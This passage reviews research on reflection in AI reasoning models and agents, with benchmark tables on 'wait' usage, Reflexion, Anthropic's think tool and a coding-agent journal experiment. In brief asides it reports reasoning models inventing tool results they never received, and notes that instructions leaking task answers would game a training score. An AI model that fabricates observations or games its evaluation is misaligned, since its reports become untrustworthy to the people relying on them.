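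However, counting reflections is error-prone. A keyword count would include a phrase such as "increase k and check again", even though it describes an ordinary search for a number. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their keyword list because it gave too many false positives, and counted a response only when both the keywords and a second language model identified reflection.

A reply from October 2026 traces the word itself. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. Some of their results:

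| Model and training | Accuracy before and after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, training on R1's solutions | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
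| OLMo-3 7B, second stage of pretraining | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

They found 18 cases where developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that didn't use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one of the 18 models, General-Reasoner, started writing the word at all regularly. Similar phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from written reasoning started using "wait". OLMo-3, whose developers have released checkpoints from every stage, started using it when they added examples of long reasoning to its training data. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its use.

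The word "wait" usually comes from a model's training text, and reinforcement learning can make it more frequent. Accuracy can improve greatly without the word, but those gains may still require checking, since a model can re-check a step without writing "wait".

The size of those gains also depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 16.9% in Kou and colleagues' table, but Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% with only the question and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. Much of that model's apparent improvement may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

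Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" and similar words signal a real error. They took the first few steps of a correct solution, made a copy with one arithmetic mistake, and had the model continue both. A hit was a word of this kind within two sentences of the mistake, and a false alarm was one in the correct version. They measured sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

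where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Hits in 50% of cases and false alarms in 16%, for example, would give a d′ of about 1. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, the words distinguished errors from correct steps better than before, but the model also used them more readily when nothing was wrong.

The growth in length may have a more mundane cause in the training formula. Liu and colleagues describe a common version of GRPO that divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. When they trained a small Qwen model without this division, and without dividing by the standard deviation, its answers stopped growing once its score levelled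 off. Its wrong answers became much shorter, without a loss of accuracy. The formula Guo and colleagues print doesn't show a division by length, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth this explains.

### What the re-checking adds

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of its findings. Everything after the first such answer counted as reflection.

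More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the model's existing answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would seem more useful.

These figures cover only the checking a model does after it reaches an answer. If a model corrects a sign error before reaching its first answer, Kang and colleagues count that as ordinary reasoning. Their results are therefore compatible with a good deal of useful self-correction at that stage.

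Stopping a model once it had produced a few plausible answers cut tokens by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be, since the loss in accuracy is about as large as the gain from the reflections.

Kang and colleagues then tested how the amount of reflection in training data affects a model. They took correct solutions that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off after the first time, the second, and so on up to the sixth, which gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because solutions with more reflection are longer, the set with the most had only 3,405 questions, against 6,754 in the set with the least. They trained two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on each set. On average, models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least, but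 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show the model several routes to the same answer.

Liu and colleagues tested R1-Zero on questions where it sometimes reflected. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may be more likely to re-check when a solution is going badly. A fairer test would start from the same partial solution and either allow or prevent the re-check.

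Some reconsideration wastes tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's written reasoning, found that the model tends to ruminate, returning to approaches it has already explored. R1 often begins a reconsideration with "wait" or "alternatively", so counting these words doesn't distinguish new ideas from repeated ones.

Written reasoning can also omit what produced the answer. In the Reflexion example about two musicians, the model's final count was a tie, so the count can't explain its answer, but being told that "Doherty" was wrong can. Other written steps seem to do little. Kou and colleagues cite studies in which many reasoning steps were decorative, and in which blocking words like "wait" barely hurt models trained by reinforcement learning. They also cite contrary evidence from a study in which changes of direction in the text coincided with changes in the model's internal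 state. Counts of reflections in transcripts, including those of Kang and Liu and their colleagues, can't detect whether a model has checked a step without saying so or written "let me check" without checking anything.

### Reasoning models inside ReAct and Reflexion

If a model already re-checks its own work, a scaffold that makes it reflect might be redundant. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested this with a framework called LaRMA. They ran three ordinary models and five reasoning models under both ReAct and Reflexion, with up to five rounds of reflection. There were nine tasks, mostly with about 55 cases each:

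- **Tool use:** deciding whether a request needs a tool, choosing one from a list, and writing the call with the right parameters.
- **Planning:** making a plan for stacking blocks, predicting the result of a plan, and revising one after something unexpected happens.
- **Problem solving:** the household game ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and HotPotQA.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the three tasks of each kind, first with ReAct and then with Reflexion.

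| Model | Tool use | Planning | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 → 87 | 26 → 50 | 61 → 70 |
| GPT-4o | 78 → 88 | 27 → 47 | 67 → 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 → 89 | 58 → 87 | 65 → 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 53 → 65 | 86 → 99 | 68 → 83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 75 → 85 | 84 → 91 | 65 → 75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 53 → 64 | 54 → 94 | 62 → 76 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 54 → 84 | 15 → 25 | 7 → 10 |
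| GLM-Zero (reasoning) | 58 → 69 | 7 → 26 | 22 → 44 |

Zhou and colleagues report Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Reflexion score for choosing tools as 18.18% in one place and 78.18% in another. The average uses 78.18% because 18.18% looks like a misprint.

They conclude that Reflexion helps reasoning models less, possibly because it overlaps with reasoning they already do. Their scores don't really support this, since the average gain across all nine tasks was about 15 points for both kinds of model. The reasoning models did improve faster, usually coming close to their best score within one or two rounds, while the ordinary models often needed four or five.

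The baseline is a single ReAct run, so Reflexion's extra attempts may account for much of the gain. This is clearest in the first tool task, where the agent answers yes or no, so a failed attempt reveals the right answer. Five of the eight models reached 100% on this task with Reflexion.

The best evidence that built-in reasoning matters comes from planning, where R1 and Claude 3.7 scored far above GPT-4o and Llama before any reflection. Claude 3.5, a non-reasoning model, scored in between. QwQ and GLM-Zero, both early previews of reasoning models, scored below all the non-reasoning models, so training a model to reason did not guarantee better planning.

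R1 and Gemini did surprisingly badly at writing tool calls. Each scored 16.22% with both ReAct and Reflexion, while the ordinary models scored above 80%. Zhou and colleagues found that the two models tended to invent the results of calls they couldn't make. The prompt asked for the call alone and forbade adding its result, so the low scores may partly reflect a failure to follow the format. But the researchers saw a similar problem elsewhere, where reasoning models sometimes planned several actions ahead and made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. More thinking makes this worse if the model does it instead of checking the real result.

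Another of their experiments is closer to the question of prescribed against free reflection. They ran ReAct with its usual written thoughts and then with actions only, leaving the reasoning models with just their built-in thinking. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with thoughts and then without:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84 → 76 | 71 → 78 | 27 → 31 |
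| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 → 84 | 71 → 87 | 31 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84 → 80 | 78 → 71 | 44 → 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89 → 95 | 76 → 89 | 31 → 44 |

Claude 3.7 did better on all three tasks without ReAct's prescribed thoughts, while R1 did slightly worse on all three. Both ordinary models needed the thoughts in ALFWorld, where the agent has to keep track of several subgoals, but not in the shop. With 55 tasks, each score has a standard error of about five or six points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The results give no evidence that ReAct's thoughts added anything to Claude 3.7's own.

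The worked examples in the prompt mattered far more. Without them, GPT-4o's ALFWorld score fell from 89% to 5% and Llama's from 84% to 11%. The drops were smaller for R1, from 84% to 64%, and Claude 3.7, from 89% to 71%. Guo and colleagues advise against giving R1 examples, because examples consistently lowered its scores in their tests. In ALFWorld, though, the examples also show which commands the game accepts, and reasoning can't fully replace that information.

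Reasoning also took time. With ReAct, R1 ran about 13 times as long as GPT-4o, although it used only about 44% more tokens than GPT-4o and fewer than Llama. Zhou and colleagues judged that R1 overthought more than Claude 3.7, most often on the shopping tasks.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues split the roles in Reflexion, with an ordinary model acting and another model writing the reflections. In planning, Llama averaged 50% when it reflected on its own failures and 71% when R1 reflected on them. The same change raised GPT-4o from 47% to 59% and Claude 3.5 from 87% to 94%. They recommend such pairs, but R1 scored 99% when it filled both roles, so the reason to use a mixed pair in planning is speed or cost. R1's reflections may also help because R1 solves the problem itself and passes on the plan, instead of only reflecting on the other model's mistake.

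### Training the Reflexion loop into a model

R1-Zero learned to re-check its work without being explicitly taught to. Other researchers build the Reflexion loop into training, so the model practices writing about its failures.

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to explain each failed attempt and then try again. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO directly rewards only the tokens of the explanation, not those of the answer. One of their two tasks is Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 73, 4 and 23 can make 76 as 4 × (4 × 23 − 73). In the other task, the model writes calls to software functions. The table gives accuracy in percent on first and second tries.

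| Model and task | Untrained, first | Untrained, second | Trained, first | Trained, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, function calls | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calls | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |

The headline gain of almost 35 points is in the smallest model's success rate on its second try, which rose from 10.2% before training to 45.0% after. Most of that improvement also appeared on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on solutions with more reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to write better reflections improves the model's reasoning in general.

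The reflections seem to have improved as well. The smallest Qwen model's second try fixed about 4% of its Countdown failures before training and about 16% afterwards. For Llama on function calls, the share rose only from 17% to 20%. Some of these second tries would have succeeded without a reflection, and the scores don't show how many.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, go further and try to make the reflection unnecessary. During training, the model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection and tries again. Reinforcement learning applies to both attempts and the reflection, which gets the same reward as the second attempt. The training program saves successful reflections in a memory for later tasks. It also trains the model to produce the successful second attempt from the original question alone, so that in use the model answers directly.

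Shi and colleagues compared training with reflection to ordinary reinforcement learning, using about equal computation. The ordinary method made ten attempts per task, while the reflection method made five first attempts and five second attempts. The largest difference was in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the researchers withheld the rules and rewarded only complete solutions. Qwen3-4B reached a final score of 0.87 out of 1 with reflection and 0.06 without. OLMo-3 7B reached only 0.20 with reflection and 0.04 without. On HotPotQA, the gain from reflection was at most 11 points.

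GRPO's formula may explain why ordinary training almost failed in Sokoban. It compares attempts at the same puzzle, so the model learns nothing when all ten score zero. A reflection that produces even an occasional success gives the model something to learn from. HotPotQA gives partial credit for partly correct answers, so ordinary training had more to work with there. But the experiment changes several things at once, including the feedback the model reads, the second attempt and the training on successful second attempts, so the headline result can't be attributed to the reflection alone.

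*R³L* (2026), which trains a similar loop, found that in most configurations retries were hardly better than first attempts when training began. Averaged over training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's retries beat its first attempts 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld but only 36.5% in WebShop, where the original Reflexion had also struggled. R³L also trains the model directly on successful corrections, because without these examples its ability to reflect and retry tended to deteriorate.

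These three methods all train the model to respond to a failure on its current task. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to write general instructions for an agent's future tasks, based on the agent's last batch of attempts. The training program scores the instructions by adding them to the agent's prompt and having it retry the same tasks. Instructions that gave away the answers to those tasks would also score well, so the model's prompt has to tell it explicitly to write for future tasks.

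## Optional thinking in Claude, with and without instructions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without ReAct's prescribed thoughts in Zhou and colleagues' tests. In March 2025, its developer, Anthropic, used it in one of the few experiments that compare free and guided reflection in the same model. Anthropic gave Claude a place to write down thoughts in the middle of a task. In some runs the prompt explained how to use it, and in others it didn't.

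### A tool that only records a thought

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* describes a tool whose only input is a piece of text called a thought. When Claude calls the tool, the scaffold adds the thought to a log, and Claude continues the task. The description Claude sees states that the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database" and suggests using it for complex reasoning or as a kind of memory.

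Claude 3.7 could already reason at length before it began a response, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. But an agent often doesn't get the information it needs until later, for example when it looks up a customer's booking. The "think" tool let Claude stop and think at that point. A call to the tool is much like a thought in ReAct, except that Claude can finish a task without calling it.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had already given a similar "think" function to earlier models in *τ-bench*. It didn't improve the models' scores, perhaps because developers hadn't trained them to reason that way.

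### What pass^k measures

Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and calls functions that read or change a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the agent told the customer everything they needed to know. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

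Yao had led the work on ReAct and Shinn had led the work on Reflexion, but they didn't try Reflexion here. They considered it unrealistic because a real agent gets only one chance to serve a customer.

To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

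pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five trials. Then pass^1 is 80%, pass^2 is 6/10 or 60%, pass^3 is 4/10 or 40%, and pass^5 is zero. Pass@2 would be 100%, since any two of the five trials include at least one success. GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 below 25%.

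### Airline results

Anthropic compared four setups on the airline tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Setup | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 33.2 | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| Think tool, no instructions | 40.4 | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| Extended thinking, no tool | 41.2 | 29.0 | 16.0 |
| Think tool with instructions | 58.4 | 44.4 | 34.0 |

The text on the same page gives different pass^1 scores for two of these setups, 57.0% with instructions and 37.0% with no thinking. The table is probably right, because its scores correspond to whole numbers of successful conversations if each of the 50 tasks was run five times. Of those 250 conversations, 58.4% is 146 and 33.2% is 83, while the scores in the text would require 142.5 and 92.5. R&D World also gives 58.4% as Claude 3.7's airline score. The tool and instructions together added 25 points according to the table and 20 according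 to the text.

The instructions required Claude to use the otherwise optional tool after every tool result, before taking any action or replying to the customer. Each time, Claude had to list the relevant rules, check that it had all the information it needed, verify that its plan complied with the policy, and look for mistakes in the results. Two worked examples followed. In this experiment, Claude scored 18 points higher on a single trial with guided reflection than with free reflection.

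The difference in consistency was even larger. With instructions, Claude solved 17 of the 50 tasks in all five trials. With the tool alone it solved five, the same number as with no thinking. Anthropic writes that the improvements from the tool lasted up to k = 5, but this is true only with instructions.

However, the instructions also helped Claude understand the airline's policy. In one worked example, a customer wants three tickets to New York with two checked bags each. The example shows that a regular member would pay $150 for the three extra bags and a silver member nothing, then lists how many gift cards and certificates a customer can combine. The airline tasks depend heavily on such rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while its shop score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Anthropic didn't test the same examples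 without the tool, or with extended thinking, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reflecting at the right moments and how much from seeing the rules applied.

Anthropic calls the prompt "optimized" but doesn't report which tasks it used for this. If those included the 50 test tasks, the score is too high. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) discarded the results of another τ-bench agent after discovering that its worked examples included actual tasks from the benchmark.

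Scores on these tasks also depend heavily on the setup. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, lists Claude 3.7 at 56.0% in a single run with an ordinary tool-calling scaffold, nearly as high as Anthropic's score with instructions. One run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 56.0% and Anthropic's baseline. Claude may have had the think tool in that run too, since it is part of τ-bench's standard environment.

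### Shop and coding results

On the shop tasks, Anthropic tested the tool only without instructions:

| Setup | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| Extended thinking, no tool | 77.0 | 54.8 |
| Think tool, no instructions | 81.2 | 62.6 |

Anthropic concludes that room to think is enough, without instructions, when the policy is easy to follow. That is plausible, but the gain in pass^5 is five more tasks out of 115, which could be chance. The test also didn't include a version with instructions, so it can't show whether they would have added more.

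Anthropic also added the tool to its setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Performance rose by 1.6% on average, based on 30 samples with the tool and 144 without. The gain is small, though too consistent to be chance. Claude still chose whether to think, but this version of the tool's description included a suggestion to brainstorm several fixes after finding the source of a bug and judge which would be simplest and most effective.

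The tool did not improve results when a task needed only one tool call or several simultaneous calls, or when the instructions were simple. It was most useful in long chains of calls where each step depended on the last.

### From a switch to the model's own decision

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, as an ordinary model and a reasoning model in one. Users chose whether to turn on extended thinking, and developers could cap it at any number of tokens up to 128,000.

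Anthropic has since added a note to its page on the think tool, recommending extended thinking instead in most cases because that feature has improved. Anthropic did not publish new τ-bench scores with the note, and in the original scores extended thinking was no better than the tool. But the tool's main advantage was that it let Claude think between tool calls, and Anthropic says Claude can now do this without any special tool or setting.

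Models since Claude 4.6 also choose for themselves whether and how much to think, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. The developer's effort setting shifts that choice:

| Effort | Claude's thinking |
|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and none on simple tasks |
| Medium | Moderate, sometimes none on simple questions |
| High (default) | Almost always, and deep on complex tasks |
| Extra high | Always deep, with extended exploration |
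| Max | Always, with no constraint on depth |

An effort level guides how deeply Claude thinks but doesn't fix the number of tokens. To set a firm limit, a developer has to cap the combined tokens for the thinking and the answer. If Claude reaches the cap while still thinking, the user gets no answer.

On several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers can no longer turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide for current models as of December 2026, these models can still answer easy questions without thinking. But at high effort and above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply. It is also harder to steer with instructions. Anthropic recommends adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message to suppress thinking, but when it tested such an instruction on Fable 5.2, the model kept thinking at medium effort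 and above.

Researchers could test self-directed timing directly by running the same model with adaptive thinking and with the older mode, in which the developer turns thinking on and sets a budget. Anthropic has made this comparison and reports that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" in internal evaluations, but it doesn't give scores, name the tasks or say how many tokens each mode used.

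### Anthropic's advice on telling Claude how to reason

The same guide recommends general instructions over prescribed steps, claiming that a prompt such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by hand. For a maths problem, an earlier Anthropic guide, which was online in October 2025, advises developers to ask Claude to think in great detail, consider several approaches, and try another if the first one fails, rather than telling it to identify the variables, set up the equation and solve for x. It recommends adding more specific steps after reading Claude's thinking and seeing where it goes wrong.

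In 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude's creativity "may exceed" a person's ability to prescribe the best way of thinking. It is now more confident, writing in its current guide that Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe".

But Anthropic still prescribes reflection in some cases. The current guide recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. For complex research, its sample prompt tells Claude to develop competing hypotheses, track its confidence in them, and regularly criticise its plan. The guide also advises developers to ask Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before finishing, and claims this reliably catches errors, especially in coding and maths.

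Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions such as "double-check your answer", along with any extra verification steps in the scaffold. The model already checks its own work, so these instructions make it check too much. According to Anthropic, removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality". Liu and van der Schaar predicted this for procedures designed for weaker models. But the general guide also covers newer models, such as Opus 5.5, and lists only Opus 5 as an exception. Whether it helps to ask a model to check its work may therefore depend on how Anthropic trained it, and not just on how capable it is.

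Anthropic made a similar change to its coding agent, Claude Code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of the agent's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It moved the instructions for verification and code review into separate files that Claude opens when it judges them useful. Claude now chooses whether and when to follow the checking procedures that people still write.

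Anthropic publishes no data with any of this advice. "No measurable loss" could mean that the deleted instructions were useless, or that the evaluations were too coarse to detect their effect. The deleted instructions also covered much besides reflection, such as rules about comments in code. Anthropic charges for the tokens Claude uses to think, so it has a commercial interest in recommending more thinking. Its advice to remove checks from Opus 5 prompts goes against that interest, which makes it a little more credible.

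The advice fits Meincke and colleagues' finding that "Think step by step" adds little to a reasoning model. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's airline results, in which detailed instructions worked much better than unguided thinking. The airline prompt may have helped because it supplied knowledge of the policy, while a plan like "identify the variables" only describes a method the model already has. Current models may also need less help with the policy than Claude 3.7 did, but Anthropic hasn't published a repeat of the experiment.

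### Reasoning models given a structure to follow

Published evidence from other reasoning models is more favourable to prescribed structure, at least on some problems. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, built their instructions from successful solutions instead of writing a plan by hand:

1. They collected solutions from 16 models that work with text, and had GPT-4.1 mark where each solution used any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, setting goals, or breaking a problem into parts.
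2. For each type of problem, a program chose the opening element most strongly associated with a correct answer. It then added the transitions most strongly associated with success, up to a total of seven elements.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the resulting structure into plain instructions.
4. The researchers put these instructions in front of new attempts at problems of that type.

For a dilemma, the instructions tell the model to identify the conflicting values, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and work out the consequences of each.

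Li and colleagues tested the instructions on 15 open-weight reasoning models and 11 types of problem. Each model attempted 50 problems of each type, half of which it had previously got right and half wrong. In the comparison arm, the model reasoned in its own way, so the experiment directly compares prescribed with self-directed reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Well-structured problems have clear goals and known methods, like story problems in maths. Ill-structured ones include dilemmas, design problems and case analysis.

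| Models, by accuracy without instructions | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

Across all 15 models, the average gain was only 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.6. The strongest group improved from 59.0% to 64.3%, while the two smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, lost 9.5 and 13.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan is itself demanding, and that weak models can't do it while also solving the problem.

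But ability only partly explains the results. Olmo-3-32B-Think, in the middle group, gained the most, at 9.1 points. Its smaller relative Olmo-3-7B-Think gained 6.7 points despite being in the weakest group, and Qwen3-8B, in the strongest group, gained only 1.8. The type of problem also mattered, as instructions lowered scores on logic problems by 4.0 to 7.2 points in all three groups.

The models' habits may explain why structure helped with dilemmas. They checked their work much less on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, while people who thought aloud on similar problems checked about as often on both. Li and colleagues link the models' drop in checking to training on questions with checkable answers. The models also tended to start building an answer immediately, whereas successful solutions to diagnosis problems, for example, were more likely to begin by picking out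 the relevant details.

Li and colleagues' grading method weakens the result for dilemmas. GPT-4.1 compared each response with a reference answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference for questions without a verifiable answer. Since Claude also wrote the instructions, a model that followed them may have produced answers that resembled Claude's without being better. That resemblance can't explain the strongest group's gain on well-structured problems, where the references were mostly known correct answers.

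Li and colleagues didn't test a general instruction such as "think thoroughly", so their results don't directly contradict Anthropic's advice. But the trends seem opposite. In their experiment, stronger models gained more from a prescribed structure, whereas Anthropic finds that its strongest models need less prescriptive instructions. Both may be right if a model must be fairly capable to follow a plan, but a much more capable one would come up with a good plan itself. All 15 models they tested are far weaker than current versions of Claude.

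### More thinking doesn't always help an agent

Anthropic presents a higher effort level as a way to get deeper reasoning, but independent tests of agents show that more effort doesn't reliably improve results. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort in o4-mini and three Claude models: Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Accuracy was the same or lower with more effort in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

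Their abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is an overstatement because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, a result at least this unfavourable would occur about one time in five. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that higher effort is harmful, but it does show that higher effort does not reliably improve accuracy.

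The test also covered only a modest amount of thinking. For the Claude models, the "high" setting was a budget of 4,096 tokens, about 3% of the maximum for Claude 3.7, and the lower setting was no extended thinking. Current models decide how much to think and can think for much longer, so these results may not apply to them.

How an agent uses extra effort probably matters more than the amount. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends more effort when Claude failed because it skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up halfway, and a more capable model when Claude had all the information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

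Kapoor and colleagues' transcripts suggest the same thing. On three of the benchmarks, they used a language model to find runs in which the agent took explicit steps to verify its work, such as writing tests or comparing search results. These runs were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents that fixed a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. These are correlations, and some of the difference must come from easier tasks and better models. The figure for fixing mistakes is also partly circular, since it counts only the corrections that worked.

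## Coding agents given a journal and a message board to use as they like

The "think" tool gave Claude somewhere to write during a single task, and a journal can also keep what an agent writes for later tasks. In *We Gave Our AI Agents Twitter and Now They're Demanding Lambos*, Reed (2025) describes hearing in May 2025 about a private journal for coding agents and wondering what other human tools the agents might use. He had Claude Code build a message board to go with the journal, and Claude named it Botboard.

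Agents at Reed's company posted on the message board for months. Most posts were dull notes about the work. But when a colleague mentioned a Lamborghini, an agent posted a list of demands for one, and another post read "All LAMBO code removed as requested". Reed couldn't tell whether any of this helped the agents do their jobs, so his colleague Michael Sugimura tested it.

### Seven arms and an invitation

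Reed and colleagues used 34 Python exercises from Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of difficult practice problems. In one, the program scores a game of bowling, and in another it works out who owns a zebra from a list of clues. The agents could read and run the tests for each exercise, so they had a reliable evaluator. They worked in one of four setups:

- no extra tools (the baseline)
- a journal, which the agent could write in, search by meaning and read
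- a message board, where it could post and read, but filter posts only by tag
- both the journal and the message board

Agents with tools did the 34 exercises in two passes. The first pass began with an empty database. In the second, new agents did the same exercises with access to everything the first agents had written. With the baseline, this made seven arms. Three runs per arm with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave 1,428 attempts in total.

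An "empty" database started empty but gained notes as the agents worked through the exercises in alphabetical order. An agent that reached the zebra puzzle could look up notes on the 33 exercises before it.

Every arm with tools got much the same invitation to write or to "ignore it entirely if you're in the zone". But agents with only the message board were told to browse casually and not to expect perfect results, while the other agents with tools were told they "should check" earlier work. Reed and colleagues blame the message board's weaker results on its clumsy tag filter, but the instructions may also have contributed.

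### What the agents wrote and read

The agents wrote 1,142 journal entries, or about 1.4 for every attempt in which they had a journal, and 1,091 posts. They read only 122 journal entries, after 166 searches, and 600 posts. Reed and colleagues infer that putting a problem into words, and not just finding information, drives the improvement.

These counts can't show which activity helped more, because reading one note can save more work than writing ten. For example, one agent guessed that "zebra" might be a tag and found a post with the puzzle's answer, that the Norwegian drinks water and the Japanese owns the zebra. It then immediately wrote a working solution.

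Agents sometimes read the message board after finishing a problem, too late for it to help. On the harder problems, Sonnet 3.7 did this in about 30% of runs and Sonnet 4 in about 20%. In most of these runs, the agent hadn't used the board to solve the problem. Reed and colleagues say it is unclear why performance would improve in such runs, and suggest that merely telling an agent it belongs to a team might help. Some of the improvement may also have been chance.

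The paper's best example of writing helping an agent debug is an exercise called Connect, where the program has to find a connected path across a board of hexagons. A baseline agent on Sonnet 3.7 spent 15 rounds alternating between programs that didn't work. An agent with a journal failed for five rounds, then wrote an entry that began, "The key insight I've been missing is how to correctly identify neighbors". In it, the agent worked out which cells touch each other when every row sits slightly to the right of the one above. Two rounds later, it had solved the exercise.

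Unlike many of the 2023 reflections, this entry identifies a specific mistake and a way to fix it. But, as with the entry about the missing cent, the agent may have found the answer before writing it down. The example also compares only two runs.

### The savings

Completion rates ranged from 95% to 100%, and the baseline failed only one of 102 attempts with Sonnet 3.7 and two with Sonnet 4. Reed and colleagues write that the tools help agents solve problems beyond "their individual reasoning limits", but the baseline left almost no room for improvement in completion rates, and the gains are in cost.

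The table shows the percentage change in average cost from the baseline. An exercise counts as hard if its average baseline cost was more than half a standard deviation above the mean for that model. Six exercises counted as hard for Sonnet 3.7 and four for Sonnet 4.

| Tools and database | Sonnet 3.7, all | Sonnet 3.7, hard | Sonnet 4, all | Sonnet 4, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, empty | −1.9 | −15.5 | −3.9 | −30.9 |
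| Journal, filled | −7.8 | −27.8 | −9.0 | −40.0 |
| Message board, empty | −2.3 | −39.4 | +23.2 | +7.8 |
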